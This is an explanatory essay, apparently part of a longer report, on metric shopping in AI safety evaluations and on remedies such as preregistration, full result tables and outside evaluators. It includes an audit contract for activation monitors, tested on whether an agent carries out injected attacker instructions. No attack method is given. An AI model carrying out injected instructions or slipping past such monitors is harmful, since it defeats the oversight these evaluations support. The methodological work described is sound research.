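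|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 94% | 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 80% | 91% |
| 0.9 | 57% | 63% | 69% |

When the correlation between metrics is 0.5, the chance is k / (k + 1). If the metrics always agreed, the chance would be 50% for any number of metrics.

Requiring a statistically significant lead makes metric shopping harder but doesn't prevent it. With the usual two-sided 5% test, a method that is only as good as its rival has a 2.5% chance of a significant lead on any one metric. The chance of at least one such lead is about 10% over four independent metrics and 40% over 20.

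A developer can easily have 20 options, because several other choices act like metrics:

| Choice | Two options that a developer could defend |
|---|---|
| Threshold | Limit false alarms to 1%, or to 5% |
| Test mix | Make half the prompts harmful, or 1% |
| Label mapping | Count Qwen Guard's "controversial" label as unsafe, or as safe |
| Baseline | Compare with the last system, or with an older one |
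| Averaging | Pool all the prompts, or give each dataset equal weight |

Four metrics, three thresholds, two label mappings and two ways of averaging already give 48 possible rankings of the same systems.

Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, varied the design and analysis choices in a published comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive. They combined nine selections of datasets, two metrics, four ways to fill in missing results and four ways to average, which gave 288 rankings. Eight methods came first in at least one ranking, and another four reached second. The remaining method, which ignores all information about the individual patient, ranked as high as third.

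Nobody would try all 288 combinations in good faith, so the study also simulated a researcher who adjusts one choice at a time and keeps whatever helps a favourite method. This got eight of the 13 methods to their best possible rank, and 11 methods needed no more than two adjustments. The choice of metric and datasets mattered most. The rankings weren't arbitrary, though, since one method came first or second in about half of the combinations. The study is about medical prediction, so it doesn't show how flexible safety rankings are.

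Choosing which datasets to report can be enough to change which method looks best. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) deliberately demonstrates this with a worthless method that beats the standard one on all 20 datasets shown, because the researchers picked those 20. In *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018), one kind of classifier did better on average over 66 datasets, but reporting only some of them could lead readers to the opposite conclusion. The choice of average can also matter. *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark* (2025) re-examined a chemistry benchmark on which methods using three-dimensional molecular shapes seemed better. Their advantage disappeared when the paper reported both the mean and the median of scores adjusted for each target's maximum.

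### What studies of practice have measured

Readers can rarely tell from a paper whether the researchers shopped for a metric. Nießl and colleagues point out that readers of a benchmark study can't check when the researchers made their choices. Checking would require dated evidence, such as a registered plan, an earlier draft or a log of code changes.

A missing result doesn't prove metric shopping. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no score on MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. Several leading models score above 90 on it, so it no longer separates them well. A developer might leave out a test for that reason, because it is expensive, or because the result is embarrassing, and readers can't tell which from the table.

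Most studies therefore measure how much room there is for metric shopping, or which metrics are customary. In Flores and colleagues' review of papers from three conferences, accuracy was the most common metric at ICML (machine learning) and FAccT (fairness and accountability), while AUROC was the most common at CHIL (health). A strong convention may reduce shopping, because reviewers can ask why the usual metric is missing, but it may also lead everyone to use a metric that doesn't fit the deployment.

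A metric's familiar name also gives less protection against metric shopping than it seems to. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogued 195 AI safety benchmarks and found that the same label often covers different measurements. "Safety score" can mean never leaking forbidden information on one benchmark and a weighted medical score on another. Some attack success rates count every successful jailbreak, while others count only distinct strategies or grade the severity of the reply. A developer could therefore change what a metric measures while keeping its name. Solanke gives examples of these differences but doesn't count them all.

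Choosing among versions of a model is much like choosing among metrics. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They found that some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best score. They counted 27 private versions from Meta before the release of Llama 4, but couldn't measure what Meta gained because they couldn't see those versions' scores.

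"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports a test of two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If that is a 95% margin, the best of 27 equally good versions would score about 22 points above their average by luck alone. The paper discloses that many of its authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

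A developer could also pick a safety benchmark on which more capable models score higher. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses its title to mean presenting progress in general ability as progress in safety. The paper estimated models' general ability from 12 tests and measured how closely safety scores correlated with it. The correlation was 0.79 for MT-Bench, a conversation test that developers use to measure alignment with human preferences. This shows that developers have the opportunity, but not that anyone chose MT-Bench for that reason.

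None of these studies measures how often safety researchers choose a metric after seeing the results. The direction of any bias probably varies, because researchers who publish attacks want high success rates and companies that publish safety reports want low ones. *EvalSafetyGap* warns against treating either group's reports as an unbiased census.

### What registration has achieved in medicine

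Clinical researchers have tried for decades to prevent the same problem. A trial may measure survival, pain and hospital visits, so the researchers name one primary outcome in advance and then enter the plan in a public registry. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, defines the primary outcome as the prespecified outcome that matters most to patients, doctors, policymakers and other stakeholders. It warns that naming several primary outcomes can make results hard to interpret, for the reason the arithmetic above shows.

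Many medical trials don't follow their own plans. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked new trials in five leading medical journals against their plans and found 58 misreported trials. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* reports that the 67 trials *COMPare* checked left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosing the additions.

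Those figures include minor outcomes, but primary outcomes change too. *Comparison of registered and published outcomes in randomized controlled trials* reviewed earlier studies and found a discrepancy in 31% of trials in the median study. *Comparison of Clinical Trial Changes in Primary Outcome* gives a fuller breakdown for 559 published trials:

| What happened | Trials |
|---|---|
| No registration | 4 |
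| Registration after the study ended | 92 |
| Registration with no clear primary outcome | 74 |
| Clear primary outcome in advance, changed later | 130 |
| Clear primary outcome in advance, kept | 259 |

Only 46% of the trials passed every step. Among the 130 that changed, the most common problem was that the article omitted the registered primary outcome or no longer labelled it as primary.

Making registration compulsory didn't solve this. *Is Mandatory Prospective Trial Registration Working to Prevent Publication of Unregistered Trials* looked at five psychiatry journals that require registration before a trial begins. Of 181 trials covered by the rule, 21 were unregistered and 61 were registered late, about half of them by a year or more.

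A registry also needs to keep old versions of each plan. *Completeness and changes in data reporting pharmacological interventions to treat COVID-19* covers 122 drug trials. Their registrations and articles showed 87 changes to primary outcomes between the first and last registration, but only nine between the last registration and publication. Anyone who compared the articles with only the latest plans would have missed most of the changes. Some of the changes may have been sensible, particularly if the researchers made them before seeing any results.

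A change of metric doesn't prove that someone wanted a better result, but the pattern of changes is sometimes suspicious. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* describes a 2024 study of stroke trials in which omitted outcomes were associated with negative findings and added outcomes with positive ones.

Registration has therefore made switching visible without stopping it. It may also improve reporting. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy* found that 62% of trials registered in advance defined a single primary outcome, compared with 31% of unregistered trials. The trials registered in advance were also larger and more often took place at several centres, so registration may not explain the difference. Even among those 13 trials, only four reported the single primary outcome they had registered without changing it.

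### Registering a safety test

A plan for a safety test needs to fix more than the metric. A company that wants to compare a new guard with its current one might register the following in January:

- Primary metric: recall at a 1% false positive rate, counted per message.
- Threshold: for each guard, the lowest one that flags at most 1% of 5,000 harmless messages from January.
- Test items: 500 harmful prompts that outside testers will write in February, and 5,000 harmless messages from February.
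- Labels: borderline prompts count as harmful, and missing answers count as passes.
- Averaging: every harmful prompt counts equally.
- Decision rule: the new guard wins if the 95% interval for its lead in recall is above zero and its false positive rate in February is at most 1.5%.
- Secondary results: F1, AUROC, and expected cost at cost ratios from 10 to 1,000, with "no guard" included.

The February items matter because a registered plan is weak evidence if the test already exists. Researchers register a drug trial before the patients' outcomes have occurred, but a developer can run a public benchmark in an afternoon, see which metric looks best and then register it.

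*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to reduce p-hacking in research that uses language models to label data. Researchers register their procedure, then run it on the next suitable model released. The paper tests this on two tasks with no real effect to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020, before chatbots were widely available. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, when the second day had fewer half the time.

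The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings, some of which produced a false effect. When a combination produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 74% of cases on the first task and 73% on the second. The team then registered the procedure in March 2026 and waited for an eligible model. On the first, Grok 4.20, six of seven false effects disappeared. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for that share runs from about 42% to almost 100%.

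New data helps less when metric shopping exploits a real trade-off. The trade-off will probably be the same next month, so the same guard will do best on the same metric again. The company then needs to justify the metric by the consequences of errors, because registering a metric in advance doesn't show that it's the right one.

*Reproducibility* (2025) reported that AI research venues didn't require preregistration. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) found that developers' reports on chemical and biological risks varied considerably. It suggested a looser form of preregistration, in which developers would publish in advance which results would indicate a substantial increase in risk, but could revise their interpretation later. This would make it easier to notice when a developer quietly changed its standard, but it would bind developers much less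 than a fixed decision rule.

### Publishing enough to recalculate the ranking

If a developer publishes the number of hits, misses, false alarms and correct passes for every system, readers can calculate any metric that uses a single threshold. They can then choose one that better suits their own deployment, which makes a selective headline much less misleading. With scores for each item, readers can also try different thresholds and calculate paired confidence intervals. If the prompts are dangerous, the developer can publish item numbers, labels and scores without the text.

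*Rewarding Success as Risk* (2026) shows why detailed records matter even when nobody is shopping for a metric. It examines a safety leaderboard for AI models that control robots and finds a defect in the released scoring program. The safety cost could rise when a robot succeeded at its task, which would steer users towards less capable systems. The paper recommends logging each trial and each safety rule separately, so that others can apply corrected scoring without rerunning the robots. It also recommends recording the scoring program's version and testing each new version without a real robot policy, much like the do-nothing checks for guards.

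Researchers can also recalculate results under other metrics themselves. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) repeated its analysis of R-Judge, a benchmark for agent safety, under four metrics, because F1 doesn't count harmless items correctly passed and specificity (the share of harmless items that pass) doesn't count harmful items correctly flagged. Its main conclusions held under all four. One result, which the paper had already labelled exploratory, depended on the metric.

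Developers can also plot expected cost over a range of cost ratios, using software that Flores and colleagues released. They still need to justify the range, since a developer could start it just above the ratio at which a rival intervention stops performing better.

However, full counts don't show what a developer left out. A developer can test on six datasets and publish complete tables for three. Only a registered plan or a record of every run would show the other three.

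### Outside evaluators

Even honest developers have reasons to favour their own methods. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (2012) points out that developers spend most of their effort on the new method and may exclude its best rivals without realising it. *Benchmarking in cluster analysis* (2018) describes a survey of seven computational science journals, which found that papers introducing a new method never seemed to be negative about it. This may be partly because researchers don't write papers about methods that fail.

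There is little direct evidence on outside testing. *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022) re-tested four methods using a different study's design, and three did worse. The paper says four methods are too few to generalise from.

Outside evaluators still have to choose a metric, and Nießl and colleagues found their 288 rankings in a study that was meant to be neutral. Evaluators can also set rules that let developers choose which results to publish, as Chatbot Arena did. An outside evaluator helps most when it also controls which results appear. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private versions, and limit how many versions a company can test at once.

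### A contract with eight fields

Gao's audit of monitors that read a model's internal activations is a working example of several of these remedies. Before each test, a contract fixes eight things. This is how it applied to the test on prompt injections:

| Field | What it fixes | Prompt-injection test |
|---|---|---|
| Target | What the monitor predicts | Whether the agent carries out the attacker's instructions |
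| Observability | What a rival monitor could see at that moment | The visible history, up to the injected text |
| Identity | What counts as the same case, so that it can't be in both training and test data | The user's task and the fixed version of the model |
| Timing | When the monitor gives its score | At the agent's first request after reading the injected text |
| Unit | What an alarm counts against | A case of ten attempts |
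| Comparator | The rival monitor | One that uses text, details of the tools and another model's forecasts |
| Calibration | The data and rule for setting the threshold | Separate harmless cases, with a fixed rule |
| Cost | What errors and monitoring cost | False alarms and catches, with review costs recorded as unmeasured |

The fields rule out many choices a developer could otherwise make afterwards. For example, switching from attempts to cases would change the unit and therefore the claim.

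The contract also limits what Gao can claim. The lowest-level claim is that the monitor's scores rank new cases usefully. The next is that the monitor beats a strong rival that sees the same visible information, by a margin whose confidence interval is above zero. The highest is that the monitor works as an alarm, which requires a threshold set on separate data, enough test cases, a false positive rate within the limit and a recall that meets a minimum set in advance.

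A small program reads the frozen results and returns the highest level they support. It can't retrain a monitor, search for a better threshold or select a subset of the data. If evidence for a level is missing, the program doesn't assign that level. Of Gao's four tests, two reached the middle level, two reached the lowest and none reached the highest.

Gao writes that nobody can promote evidence "by renaming the target after the experiment". The retrained refusal probe was tempting to promote because it caught more at the 10% setting despite a lower AUROC, but Gao kept it exploratory. In the prompt-injection test, a secondary version of the monitor had a much higher AUROC than the primary one, and Gao kept it secondary. Switching would have given the paper a more impressive headline, but the secondary version caught nothing at the 5% setting. That test also had 38 harmful cases instead of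 the required 40, and Gao reported the shortfall without adding more.

The contract has limits. Gao had seen earlier results for two of the four tests before writing the plan for them, and the same person wrote the rules and ran the tests. Gao recorded digital fingerprints of the frozen files, which show whether a file has changed. But a fingerprint proves when someone made the file only if an outsider recorded it at the time.

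### When the registered metric is the wrong one

A team may preregister F1 as its metric and then discover that a guard that flags everything would score highest. Choosing a guard by F1 would then be a mistake, and so would leaving F1 out of the report. The team can report F1 as planned, explain the problem, and add expected cost as an exploratory result. Readers can then see which analysis came first and judge whether the reason for the change is convincing.

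Some researchers already do this. The Gemini probe team published its rankings under both the old and new weights. Gao corrected how the audit treats scores exactly equal to the threshold and reported that no test decision changed. *Frontier Lag* (2026), a registered audit of how academic papers describe AI capabilities, lists its departures from the plan in a separate section.

Teams can anticipate some changes to their evaluations. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) recommends registering rules for what to do after a pilot test, such as using harder items if accuracy is above 90%. A safety team could likewise decide in advance which metric it will use if harmful messages are too rare to estimate recall.

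Announcing a metric early also gives developers time to optimise for it. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a closely related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks. Registration doesn't prevent this, because it only restricts choices made after seeing the results. Evaluators can keep the test items secret and replace them regularly. They can also pair the main metric with one that gets worse if developers over-optimise for the first, such as the over-refusal rate alongside the attack success rate.

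Strict plans could discourage people from looking for anything unexpected. Vaccaro responds that researchers can explore freely if they label the results as exploratory and confirm the interesting ones in a new registered test. Gao's retrained probe needs such a test, with a fresh set of requests and a plan that names the new training method in advance.

Any single registered metric is also somewhat arbitrary, so researchers can register several and a rule for combining them. If a guard must lead on all four metrics to win, a guard that is only as good as its rival has a 6% chance of winning by luck when the metrics are independent, and a 20% chance when their correlation is 0.5. Many comparisons will have no winner under this rule, which is often the right result when two guards make different kinds of error.

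Private searching is the hardest problem to solve. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 versions of an experiment on whether an irrelevant number sways a language model's estimates, and the effects ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could run all of them for little money and register only the one that worked. Vaccaro's template therefore has researchers report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. They can lie about this, although shared logs make lying riskier. Testing on messages or models that don't exist yet requires less trust in the researcher but delays the result.
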